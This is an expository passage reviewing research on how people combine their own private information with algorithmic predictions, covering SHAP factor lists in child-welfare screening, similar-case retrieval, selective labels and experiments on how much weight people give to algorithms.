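The most detailed study of a factor list at a child-welfare agency is an early paper, *Sibyl* (2021). Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model used 461 features, including ages, past referrals and court involvement, to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It was a weighted sum trained with LASSO, a method that sets many of the weights to zero, and it converted each prediction to a score from 1 to 20.

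The county's screening teams spent five to ten minutes on a case, much of it identifying facts that made abuse more or less likely and weighing them against each other. When three teams tried the score on past referrals without any explanation, all three had reservations and tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their own view. One team said it did not understand the score well enough to know how to use it. A different team, surprised by a high score, went back to the family's history.

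Zytek and colleagues then designed a tool called Sibyl. Its main screen listed each factor with its value and a bar for its SHAP contribution, red for factors that raised the score and blue for those that lowered it. The researchers used the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors", and avoided "positive contribution" because an increase in risk is bad news to a screener. A second screen, the sandbox, let users change up to four values and see the new score. Other screens showed which factors most affected the model's scores overall and what past cases with the same score had looked like. The researchers dropped a screen of similar individual cases before the tests, after screeners warned that it could bias decisions.

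Twelve non-experts, all data scientists or social scientists, tested the tool first, followed by 13 of the screeners. For each case, they read a description of the suspected abuse, looked at the score and the explanations, and decided whether the agency should investigate. They also said which screens had helped. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and the non-experts 75.

| Screen | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to non-experts |
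|---|---|---|
| Factors for this case | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Past cases with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Overall importance of factors | 0% | 0% |

These figures measure reported helpfulness, not accuracy. The case descriptions were real referrals with the names changed, but the factor values were synthetic, so there were no true outcomes to check the decisions against. The factor screen may have improved the screeners' judgement, made it worse or only made them more confident in a decision they would have made anyway.

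The two groups differed much more in how they used the score. Non-experts reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One non-expert who could not make sense of a description deferred to the model completely. The screeners may have relied on the model less because they had more knowledge of their own, although the distrust they had expressed earlier could also explain the difference.

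Screeners also explained what made them trust the model more or less. The most common reason for trusting it, given in 10 answers, was that the score matched their own intuition. Another 5 answers cited the number of factors listed, such as "very few risk factors". The number of factors is a poor guide, because one strong factor can outweigh several weak ones and related features can take up several lines of the list.

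Some participants trusted the model less because it ignored factors they knew about. One screener, for example, thought a case belonged with the police instead of the child-welfare agency. Only 3 of the 12 answers that explained low trust gave this reason, which is too few to show how common it is. Losing trust also may not be the right response, because a missing fact may justify a large adjustment in one case without making the model less reliable in others.

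The list itself confused people, partly because the model had one feature for a child's age in years and others for age groups, such as under one year old. An age group could therefore make a large contribution while age in years made none. The researchers combined these features and added up their contributions. They also reduced the display to the ten largest factors, with the full list available on request. This made the screen easier to read, but a user who wants to check whether the model includes a particular fact has to search the full list.

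Another screener saw that two missing dates of birth for parents had lowered a score and could not see why that would be protective. Zytek and colleagues concluded that users mainly wanted to learn about the family from the factors, whereas SHAP describes how the model reached its score. An oddity in the agency's record-keeping can accurately explain a score without helping a screener judge a child's safety.

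The researchers saw no evidence that screeners used the explanations to correct errors in the model's logic, although the factor screen could have helped them remove one factor's wrong contribution to a score and keep the rest. They suggest that screeners had too little time and were already analysing each case themselves, treating the score as an additional warning. When screeners did not believe a score, they tended to discount it altogether.

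### Do factor lists improve predictions?

A direct test would give people both a factor list and a relevant fact that the model lacks, then measure their accuracy. Recent experiments have mostly studied either factor lists or such facts, but not both together.

Feddersen asked online workers, most of them with some connection to sales or management, to review two-week sales forecasts for three food products. One group saw only the forecast, a second also saw its components, such as weekday and holiday effects, and a third could also edit those components. Seeing the components reduced the amount of harmful adjustment and made adjustments less variable. Being able to edit them led to the most harmful adjustments overall. Users were most satisfied with the version that showed only the forecast.

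The participants in this experiment had no special knowledge of the products, so there was little to gain from adjusting. The result suggests that a list can discourage unjustified changes. It does not show whether a list would help a manager with inside knowledge make a better adjustment, and a list could be harmful if it also discouraged justified changes.

Guo and colleagues found no such benefit from an ordinary SHAP list in a 2025 experiment with 421 people. Participants guessed house prices, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's predictions. Here the model had the additional information, because the researchers hid the meaning of two features from participants by labeling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y". Seeing the predictions alone reduced the average error by 5.96 percentage points, and seeing them with a SHAP list reduced it by 5.88.

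A third version highlighted the factors through which the model's prediction added most to what people already knew. The researchers had identified these by collecting other people's unaided guesses beforehand. This version reduced the error by 6.94 points, a reliable improvement over the other two. An ordinary list highlights the factors that moved the prediction most, which the reader may already have taken into account. Guo and colleagues leave to future work the case where the person has private information, as people at a hotline usually do.

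Users in Holstein and colleagues' earlier experiment had facts that the model lacked. They received reminders of which facts those were, instead of a list of how much each factor contributed to the score. The reminders changed how users combined the information but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

Some developers now use language models to turn factor lists into prose. *ContextualSHAP*, a 2025 paper on one such system, reports that users strongly preferred charts with written explanations and found them easier to understand. Like the Sibyl study, this is evidence about what people like, and experiments that measure accuracy have been less encouraging.

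Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults' incomes were above a certain level. Everyone saw the person's details and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. Some also saw its explanation, in a neutral or a persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change how accurate people were. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation. Further analysis suggested that much of the increase across the explanation groups came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

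The experiment bears only indirectly on factor lists, because GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions rather than summarising another model's factors, and the participants had no additional facts. It still points to a danger for people who know something the model does not, since a fluent explanation may make a prediction more convincing even though the prediction still leaves out what they know.

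Lukassen and colleagues tested written explanations based on actual SHAP values, but used language models in place of human readers. The SHAP values came from a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. In one task, the language models had to estimate how large the error in each forecast was. They chose the right range 41.7% of the time when given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy statistics, and 39.2% when also given a written explanation. This difference was not significant, and explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the study's five tasks, which produced 2,730 judgements in total.

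The explanations did increase the stand-ins' stated confidence across the study, and a control condition indicated that the mere presence of text caused the increase. When the inputs were unlike anything in the training data, the explanations also appeared to make the stand-ins less likely to notice unreliable forecasts. People might respond differently, but the pattern resembles the one in Marusich and colleagues' experiment.

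Designing a better list for people with private information is hard because the designer usually doesn't know what that information is. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, a theoretical paper from 2026, considers a system that chooses which features to show to a user who draws the correct conclusions from them. It shows that the best choice for a user with no private information also gives the best worst-case result when the designer can't tell what the user knows, because private information can't hurt someone who reasons correctly. This result doesn't apply to a screener who sees "+4" beside the child's age and then counts the age again by adding more points because the caller said the child was a baby.

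## What can be learned from similar past cases?

People can use earlier cases to judge the effect of a fact that the model lacks. If callers described a threat in a few past referrals that otherwise resembled the present one, what happened to those children is evidence of how much a threat matters. Some systems help by showing past cases with similar features, along with their outcomes.

### How software finds similar cases

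The usual method is nearest-neighbour retrieval. Developers choose which features to compare and how much weight to give each one. The software then calculates a distance between the new case and every past case, and displays the cases with the smallest distances. A common formula is

distance = √( Σ wⱼ × [(xⱼ − zⱼ) / sⱼ]² ),

where xⱼ and zⱼ are the values of feature j in the new case and the past case, wⱼ is the feature's weight, and sⱼ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. The sum runs over all the features.

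Suppose a new referral concerns a one-year-old whose family has two past referrals. In past case A, the child was four and the family also had two referrals. In past case B, the child was also one, but the family had five. If the standard deviations are 5 years for age and 3 for referrals, and both weights are 1, A is at a distance of 0.6 and B at a distance of 1, so A is more similar. If the developers give age a weight of 4 because very young children are more vulnerable, A's distance rises to 1.2 and B becomes more similar. Without dividing by sⱼ, the distances would also depend on the units. With age in months and both weights at 1, A would be at a distance of 36 and B at 3.

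The weights are hard to choose well. The similar-cases screen that Zytek and colleagues designed for Sibyl weighted every factor equally. But the county's model gave many factors little or no weight, so a family could appear dissimilar because of details that hardly affected its score.

The outcomes of the most similar past cases are a second prediction from the same features, and usually a worse one, because it rests on few cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) used retrieval in two prediction tasks. Copying the outcome of the nearest past case would have been right 63% of the time in one task and 60% in the other, while the models were right in 80.8% and 75.4% of test cases. A screener who sees a score of 20% and then learns that 4 of 20 similar families ended in placement should not treat the agreement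 as independent confirmation.

### Finding the cases that share the extra fact

Suppose the caller in that case has reported a threat, and the model has no data on threats. The retrieval could not take threats into account either, so the 20 families include some with threats and some without. Unless the screener can find out which families had threats, the list adds little to the score.

If she can read the notes from the old calls, she might find that 5 of the 20 mention a threat, and that 3 of those 5 ended in placement, compared with 1 of the other 15. This comparison is better than general experience because all 20 families have roughly the same features, so it avoids much of the double counting in the earlier example of police visits. In that example, comparing families with the same referral history would have shown that the visits made no difference.

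Five cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, though. With 3 placements in 5 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, three or more placements would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would be equally unusual. The count is reasonably compatible with any rate in between.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. If threats made no difference and the 4 placements fell at random among the 20 families, there would be about a 3% chance of at least 3 falling among the 5 families with threats. But this assumes that the screener was looking only for threats. If she compared ten unrelated facts, each as common as threats, the chance of finding at least one pattern this strong by luck would be about 28%.

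Callers reported threats in 3 of the 4 cases that ended in placement and 2 of the 16 that did not. Taken at face value, these counts give a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise the risk from 20% to 60%. A screener who reduced the ratio to 3 because the sample is small would put the risk at 43%.

A longer list would help only up to a point. If it included 100 families with threats, and 60 of them ended in placement, the interval would narrow to between about 50% and 70%. But if one family in four had a threat, finding 100 would mean reading about 400 files, and the families further down the list would be less and less like the present one.

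The notes can also be misleading. A screener who wrote nothing about a threat may not have asked about one. If investigators add to the file later, the most serious cases will probably have the fullest notes, and threats will seem more closely linked to placement than they are. It is safer to use only what the screener wrote at the time of the call.

### Past cases with no outcome

Outcomes may be missing for some of the most informative families because the agency never investigated them. This selective labels problem also arises outside child welfare. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that a bank sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of rearrest, which courts observe only among defendants released on bail.

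*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the result as a change in what a model estimates. Let D = 1 mean that a person chose to act on the case. A model trained on the observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of outcome Y among cases with features X that someone had already judged worrying. The screener needs P(Y | X), the probability among all cases with those features.

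The difference affects a list of similar cases in the same way. Suppose 100 past referrals closely resemble the new one. Screeners investigated all 10 in which the caller reported a threat. They also investigated 30 of the other 90, because something else in those calls worried them.

| Past referrals | Number | Placements if all were investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, investigated | 10 | 6 |
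| No threat, investigated | 30 | 6 |
| No threat, not investigated | 60 | 3 |

The agency knows the outcomes of 40 referrals, of which 12, or 30%, ended in placement. The rate for all 100 would have been 15%. The records also understate how much a threat matters. The recorded placement rate is 60% with a threat and 20% without one, but the true rate without one is 10%, or 9 in 90.

If screeners had investigated only the threats that sounded credible, the 60% would instead be too high for a threat that a caller mentions vaguely.

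Statistical corrections usually rely on the doubtful assumption that screeners saw nothing relevant outside the data. Without that assumption, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers about whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions, and only for certain measures of error. Even with the assumption, a single answer requires that every type of case had some chance of being observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that selective labels also make new systems harder to test, because the test data come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

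Another approach treats the earlier decisions as evidence. If experienced screeners almost always decline to investigate a kind of referral, they may know that the risk is low. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using such agreement to supplement the training data when it seems to come from expertise. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method that combines experts' decisions with observed outcomes. In simulations where outcomes were known only for investigated cases, the method performed best except in the situation where its developers had said it could fail. In practice, however, screeners may also agree because they share a bias.

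### Why screeners were wary of similar cases

The Sibyl screen showed the current family and the most similar past cases in rows along a shared timeline, which marked referrals, investigations and removals. When Zytek and colleagues first asked screeners about the idea, some wanted to see similar cases they had handled, while others thought it would be too much to take in in the few minutes they had.

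The screeners had a more basic objection to the design. They explained that good practice discourages basing a decision on past cases that seem similar, because this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if screeners mostly investigate families like those whose children were removed in the past, some of those investigations will end in removal and add similar cases to the records. Families who are not investigated will add no removals to the records, even if their children are at equal risk.

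Zytek and colleagues left the screen out of the tool for live decisions, but county officials thought it would be useful in later reviews of unusual scores and said they had used this kind of explanation in such reviews before. The researchers then added more detailed timelines to the design. The screen suits reviews better, partly because reviewers have time to read the files. Reviewers also want to know why the model gave a certain score, and cases with similar features are good evidence about that because the model scores a case only from its features.

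Screeners in Allegheny County were more divided. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed 12 call screeners and supervisors about possible changes to the county's risk tool (*Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, 2022). One design showed the three most similar past cases and their outcomes, using real cases with identifying details removed. Of the nine people asked about it, six thought it would be at least somewhat useful, two did not, and one was unsure.

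Those in favour thought similar cases could make decisions more consistent across workers. One call screener also wanted facts and trends to support her recommendations in high-stakes cases. Others worried that a screener would assume that similar cases must end in similar ways, and so repeat past biases. A supervisor rejected the comparison altogether: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case."

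Taken literally, this objection would also rule out the risk score, which is based on what happened to other families too. It is much stronger against comparing families on administrative data alone. Another worker, discussing a different design, pointed out that a mother's four referrals might all concern the same incident, or come from neighbours reporting one another in retaliation. Her family would look the same in the database as one with four separate, well-founded reports. One call screener said the value of a similar case would depend on how much detail was available about it. Kawakami and colleagues suggest letting workers help define what counts as similar.

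The outcomes of past cases also need interpretation. Kawakami and colleagues note that a family may have no further referrals because an investigation put it in touch with services that helped. A screener who saw only that no referrals followed might wrongly conclude that there had been no need to investigate.

Searching for similar past cases can also show that a case has few close matches. Another design warned workers that a referral was unusual when few past cases were within a certain distance of it, and listed the features that made it unusual. Workers were more receptive to this than to a curve showing the uncertainty of the score. One recalled a child with serious behavioural health problems whose local records were incomplete because the child had been treated in another county. The score was low, but the case needed investigation. A warning about missing records could have helped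 there. However, a supervisor said she could already spot unusual referrals by reading them.

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed workers about sketches of designs, so the interviews show what the workers expected to find useful. The study did not test whether any of the designs improved decisions.

### An experiment with factor lists and similar cases

Chen and colleagues did measure accuracy, in an experiment with 26 people, most of whom had considerable experience with machine learning. Half read a short profile and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read an online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five.

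After five practice cases with feedback, participants decided 16 cases alone. They then decided the same cases again in a new order, with a model's prediction and an explanation, while thinking aloud. For eight cases, the explanation was a list of factors from LIME, which approximates the model near that case with a weighted sum. For the other eight, it was the two nearest cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

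| | Alone | With factor list | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The researchers deliberately chose cases that the model often got wrong, so its accuracy was 62.5%. Adding up the decisions from both tasks shows where the two explanations differed. The table compares participants' answers to the same cases before and after they saw the model's prediction.

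| Explanation | Model's prediction | Decisions | Correct alone | Correct with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor list | Right | 130 | 95 | 114 |
| Factor list | Wrong | 78 | 31 | 16 |
| Similar cases | Right | 130 | 88 | 114 |
| Similar cases | Wrong | 78 | 38 | 34 |

When the model was right, people did equally well whether the explanation was a list of factors or a set of similar cases. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by about half with factor lists but only slightly with similar cases.

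In Chen and colleagues' experiment, no group saw the model's predictions without an explanation, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from the factor lists and how much from the wrong predictions. Guo and colleagues' later house-price experiment did include such a group, and adding an ordinary factor list barely changed accuracy. It is safer to conclude from Chen and colleagues' results that people resisted wrong predictions better with similar cases than with factor lists. Even this is tentative, because the sample was small and the researchers call their statistical analysis exploratory.

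They explain the difference through intuition, meaning the beliefs and rules of thumb people bring to a decision. Participants overrode the model for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer, such as the participant who ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he believed hauling private goods paid well. Some disagreed with how the model seemed to treat a particular feature. Others saw signs that the model was unreliable for that kind of case.

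Factor lists tended to weaken people's own view. In the biographies, coloured highlights marked the words that had influenced the prediction, and one participant said they made him "think less". Participants also found it hard to judge whether a factor's contribution was the right size, and some rejected a correct prediction because they disagreed slightly about one factor. With similar cases, participants could read the new case and form an opinion before looking at the similar ones.

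Similar cases were also a clear warning when the model had been wrong about both. This happened in 23 of the 78 decisions where its new prediction was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. Participants answered 20 of those 23 correctly. They answered only 9 of 33 correctly when the model had been right about both similar cases but was wrong about the new one. Chen and colleagues suggest that an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples because it showed only past cases that the model had predicted correctly.

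A system that displays past cases should show both what the model predicted for them and what happened. The model's errors are harder to spot when it produces a risk score, because it would take many similar cases, not one or two, to show that the scores were consistently too low.

Participants had no private information about the people in the profiles, but they could notice things in the biographies that the model did not use, such as writing style. The model used only the words in each biography, regardless of their order. In one case, it predicted "teacher", but a participant noticed that the biography and both similar ones mentioned sophisticated art venues. The similar biographies were of professors, so the participant correctly overrode the prediction. This is the same reasoning as the screener's search for threats in old call notes, except that here the extra fact was visible in the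 examples.

The gain over the model alone depended on how often the model was wrong. If the models had made errors at their usual rate, and participants had responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the study, accuracy with similar cases would have been about 81% for income and 76% for profession, almost exactly what the models achieved alone.

People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Eleven participants preferred factor lists, ten preferred similar cases, and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred factor lists were more accurate with similar cases.

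### Forecasting by analogy

Managers use similar cases when they forecast the effect of a promotion by recalling earlier ones. Lee, Goodwin and colleagues (2007), in *Providing support for the use of analogies in demand forecasting tasks*, address how to help forecasters do this. The main calculation is simple if the company has kept the model's original forecasts. Suppose its model has no data on promotions, and it has run four with the same discount:

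| Past promotion | Model's forecast | Actual sales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 280 | +80 |
| 2, before a holiday | 260 | 350 | +90 |
| 3 | 180 | 280 | +100 |
| 4, competitor out of stock | 220 | 430 | +210 |

The average difference estimates the right adjustment if the past promotions resemble the new one. The average is 120 for all four promotions, but 90 without the fourth. A manager who expects the competitor to have plenty of stock should add about 90 to the prediction.

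Subtracting the model's forecast rather than ordinary weekly sales prevents double counting. Compared with ordinary sales of 200, the second promotion seems to have added 150, but the model had already predicted 60 of that because of the holiday.

Analogies are also useful for events so rare that there may be no model. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, propose that experts list similar past events, rate how similar each is to the present one, and match each past outcome to one that is possible now. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers. This resembles the index Meehl described, in which people judged the separate factors and a fixed rule combined them. When experts forecast decisions in eight conflicts, 46% of the forecasts made this way were accurate, compared with 32% of unaided forecasts, which were little better than chance.

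*Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) later found a smaller benefit from structured analogies, which improved accuracy by 5.1% over unaided judgement. The improvement was larger when the forecasters had more expertise, used more analogies or more relevant ones, and pooled them in discussion. Group methods improved accuracy more, by 22.3% with Delphi, in which experts revise their separate forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's, and by 40.6% when experts met to discuss the forecast.

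Both studies compared analogies with unaided judgement, so they do not show how much analogies would add to a model's forecast. Unlike nearest-neighbour retrieval, experts who choose their own analogies can take account of facts that no database contains. But they rely on memory, and a manager may remember one promotion that sold out in a day better than several that had little effect.

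## Do people adjust by the right amount in experiments?

A manager seldom finds out what the right adjustment to a forecast was, because sales depend on luck as well as on what she knew. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving people facts the algorithm lacks and observing how they adjust when those facts matter a lot and when they hardly matter. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) reports three experiments on this problem. In the first, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each.

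Balakrishnan and colleagues studied how much weight people give an algorithm, meaning how far they move from their own first prediction towards the algorithm's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Someone who first thinks of 100, sees a prediction of 140 and settles on 120 has given the algorithm a weight of 0.5. The researchers suspected that people lean towards using the same weight for every product, whether or not they know something valuable about it, a habit they call naive advice weighting. The experiment confirmed the bias, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

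### Why a constant weight goes wrong

The earlier sales example shows how the habit leads to errors. Demand is 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B, the algorithm has data only on A, and B averages zero. When A is 50, the algorithm predicts 211. Suppose the manager understands B's effect perfectly but estimates the rest of demand at 185 instead of 211. Her first prediction is then 26 too low, whatever B is. She always gives the algorithm's prediction half the weight in her final one.

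| | B = 100 | B = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 286 | 203.5 |
| Algorithm's prediction | 211 | 211 |
| Manager's first prediction | 260 | 177.5 |
| Her final prediction at half weight | 235.5 | 194.25 |

When B is 100, the algorithm makes her prediction worse. Her first prediction was 26 too low and her final one is 50.5 too low. When B is −10, the algorithm improves her prediction, but her final one is still 9.25 too low, and copying the algorithm would have put her only 7.5 too high. The same habit leads her to over-adhere in the first case and under-adhere in the second.

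Averaging halves her error about the facts the algorithm has, but it also removes half of what she correctly knows about B. She ought to keep the two separate. When B is 100, she gains 13 units from the first effect and loses 37.5 from the second.

In the first case, no weight between 0 and 1 would have produced the right answer of 286, because the weighted figure must lie between her prediction and the algorithm's, and both were below 286. This quite ordinary situation arises whenever the person and the algorithm are both too low for different reasons. Here, she misjudged A and the algorithm had no information about B.

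A better weight would at least vary from case to case. Suppose the manager's first predictions are typically off by 26 in either direction, and that these errors have nothing to do with B. If the right adjustment is c, the weight on the algorithm that minimises her expected squared error is

26² / (26² + c²).

The best weight is 0.11 at B = 100, where c is 75, and 0.92 at B = −10, where c is −7.5. A weight of 0.5 gives typical errors of about 40 and 14, compared with 25 and 7 at the best weights. But someone who knew c well enough to choose the best weights wouldn't need them, because she could add c to 211 and be exactly right.

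### Telling people what the algorithm uses

In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which features the model used but not how it combined them. This feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%.

Such a modest disclosure might help because it gives people a way to judge why they disagree with the algorithm. A manager might predict 260 when the algorithm predicts 211. If she has no idea what went into the algorithm's prediction, she can't tell whether she has misread the market or the algorithm has missed something, so splitting the difference is reasonable. Once she learns that the algorithm has A and lacks B, she can look at B. She has a reason to depart from the algorithm's prediction if B is large, and to stay close to it if B is near zero.

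In the third experiment, the intervention steered participants away from weighting altogether and had them use only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. The two percentages come from separate experiments, so they can't be added.

This way of adjusting also works well when the manager is somewhat wrong about B. Suppose she believes each unit of B is worth 0.6 when it is really worth 0.75. Starting from 211, she adds 60 when B is 100 and subtracts 6 when B is −10. Her predictions are 271 and 205, which are wrong by 15 and 1.5. Both are closer to the true values than the algorithm's prediction, her own first prediction and the average of the two. Her mistake about A doesn't affect these predictions because she never had to judge A.

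The method depends on the algorithm having handled A properly. It also doesn't prevent double counting, since a manager can correctly see that B is missing from the list of features and still add too much to the forecast.

### Asking only for the adjustment

An organisation would normally ask a manager for a forecast. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) proposed asking her instead how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that she has and the algorithm does not use. The algorithm then uses her answer as an input to produce the final prediction.

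The advantage comes from reducing random error. A manager who sees the same value of A on two different days may draw somewhat different conclusions from it, and her full forecast includes this inconsistency along with what she knows about B. If she is asked only for the adjustment, she doesn't need to process A, because the algorithm does so and treats A the same way every time.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Let V be the variance of the right adjustment across cases, and N the variance of the random error in what the person reports. If the algorithm has enough past reports to learn how much of each one to believe, it should use a share V / (V + N), and the expected squared error that remains is

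V × N / (V + N).

When the manager reports an adjustment, N includes only her random error in using private facts. When she gives a full forecast and the algorithm subtracts its own forecast, N also includes her random error in using the facts they share. Suppose the right adjustment is typically 30 in size, so the algorithm alone is typically wrong by 30, and the manager's random error in using the shared facts is typically 40.

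| Her typical error in using private facts | Final error if asked for a forecast | Final error if asked for an adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 25.7 | 21.2 |

The direct forecast is nearly useless in both rows because it is so noisy that the algorithm learns to give it little weight. The adjustment is very valuable in the first row but less valuable in the second, where the manager is also inconsistent in how she uses her private facts. If she used the shared facts with perfect consistency, asking for a direct forecast would work as well as asking for an adjustment.

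Ibrahim and colleagues prove results of the same form. The benefit of asking for the adjustment grows with people's random error in using public information, shrinks with their random error in using private information, and disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

Using the manager's answer as an input to the algorithm also helps when the facts overlap. If she consistently reports the whole effect of B, an algorithm trained on past reports, values of A and actual sales can learn that its forecast already includes part of that effect, and correct for it. If the company instead adds her figure to the forecast, that part is counted twice. The correction requires past reports with known outcomes and a manager who reports in roughly the same way throughout.

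### House prices with three hidden features

Holstein and colleagues' house-price experiment (2023) is closer to ordinary judgement because it used real sale prices, from Ames, Iowa, rather than constructed ones. The 664 participants, all in the United States, came from the recruitment site Prolific, Nextdoor, and Facebook groups for people such as first-time buyers and property investors. Each participant saw eight facts about a house and the prediction of a model that used only five of them. The model did not use the rating of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms or the type of heating.

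Participants predicted the sale prices of 24 houses. They learned the actual price after each of the first 12 predictions but received no feedback on the last 12, which formed the test. The researchers chose the houses so that the hidden facts raised the expected price for half of them and lowered it for the rest. Otherwise, participants could have done well just by always predicting a higher price than the model did.

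The experiment also varied what people knew about the model. One group was not told that the model lacked anything. A second group learned at the start which three features were missing. A third group learned this too, and also saw a reminder beside every house with the missing features highlighted.

| Group | How much closer than the model people were to the actual price, on average |
|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
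| Notice at the start | $15,560 |
| Notice and reminders | $20,226 |

Across all three groups, people were about $17,800 closer than the model. Neither the notice nor the reminders improved accuracy significantly over no notice, but the estimated effects are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from reminders, particularly for participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online. These participants made smaller errors with reminders, but there were only about 170 of them across the three groups.

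These figures are encouraging, but they do not establish that participants adjusted by the right amount. A model with all eight features reached 80.63% accuracy on the researchers' measure, against 69.77% for the model participants saw, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Holstein and colleagues used the fuller model only to design the study and did not compare people with it. They also had no group that predicted without a model, so some participants might have done as well by ignoring the one they saw. Everyone was tested on the same 12 houses, which is a small sample regardless of the number of participants.

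Some participants said they had done this. One with a lot of browsing experience wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all" because they were missing information. But missing information is a reason to adjust a prediction. A model that lacks the number of bathrooms may still be right about everything else, so its prediction is a good starting point for a correction.

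To find out how people used the information, the researchers estimated how well a weighted sum of the model's prediction and the three facts hidden from the model could reproduce each participant's prediction. Reminders cut the unexplained part almost in half. The change came entirely from the more experienced participants. Without reminders, they seem to have relied more on their own reading of all eight facts, including the five the model already had, which is the reprocessing that Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to avoid.

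Participants described both habits that Balakrishnan and colleagues distinguish. One who had received no notice used the model "as sort of a middle ground". Another, who had received reminders, started from the model's prediction, assumed that it was "taking an average stance" on the facts it lacked, and then moved the price up or down. The second approach is very nearly correct, and it implies that no adjustment is needed when a missing fact has an ordinary value.

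The notice at the start slightly increased errors among people with less browsing experience. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it reduced their trust in the model without showing them how to use it better, while constant reminders of which features were missing helped people limit their doubts to those features. This explanation is plausible, but the effect was small, only just significant, and the only significant result among six overlapping comparisons of accuracy, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it.

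Heating is the most instructive of the hidden facts because, as explained earlier, it could lead participants to double count. During the practice rounds, less experienced participants who had been told that the model lacked heating began to use it. By the test they had stopped, presumably because they had learned from the sale prices that it didn't help. Only 4% of all participants mentioned heating when they described their method, while 62% mentioned bathrooms. The researchers saw no double counting in the test, but they caution that 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, which made it easy to dismiss.

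### How these results compare with other experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with an AI system performed worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

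This result differs from Holstein and colleagues' partly because the two papers used different standards. Vaccaro and her co-authors required a measurement of people working alone, and compared the combination with the better of the people alone and the model alone. Holstein and colleagues compared it only with the model. If their participants' errors would have been $20,000 smaller than the model's without seeing its predictions, the same result would count as a loss by Vaccaro's standard.

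The meta-analysis also pools experiments regardless of whether participants knew anything the AI did not. It is therefore good evidence about what usually happens when a person works with an AI system, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the person knows a relevant fact that the AI doesn't.

A constant, fairly low weight on the AI could by itself produce much of the pattern that Vaccaro and her co-authors found. Suppose a person always gives the AI a weight of 0.3, and the two make unrelated errors. If the person's errors are typically 10 and the AI's 15, the combination's are typically 8.3, which is better than either alone. If the person's errors are typically 15 and the AI's 10, the combination's are 10.9, which is worse than the AI alone. This example does not show that people in those experiments used a constant weight. The pattern could also arise because people who are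 good at a task are better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

Several other experiments indicate that people give algorithms too little weight on average. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz report that radiologists partially underweighted an AI system's information relative to their own, in an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists also failed to account for the correlation between the two, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues analysed. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with AI assistance.

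People could give an algorithm too little weight because they distrust it or because they are overconfident in their own judgment. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that overconfidence was the larger cause. People overestimated the precision of their own information by more than they underestimated the precision of the AI's. The researchers recommend automating the cases in which the AI is confident and giving people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added negligibly to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

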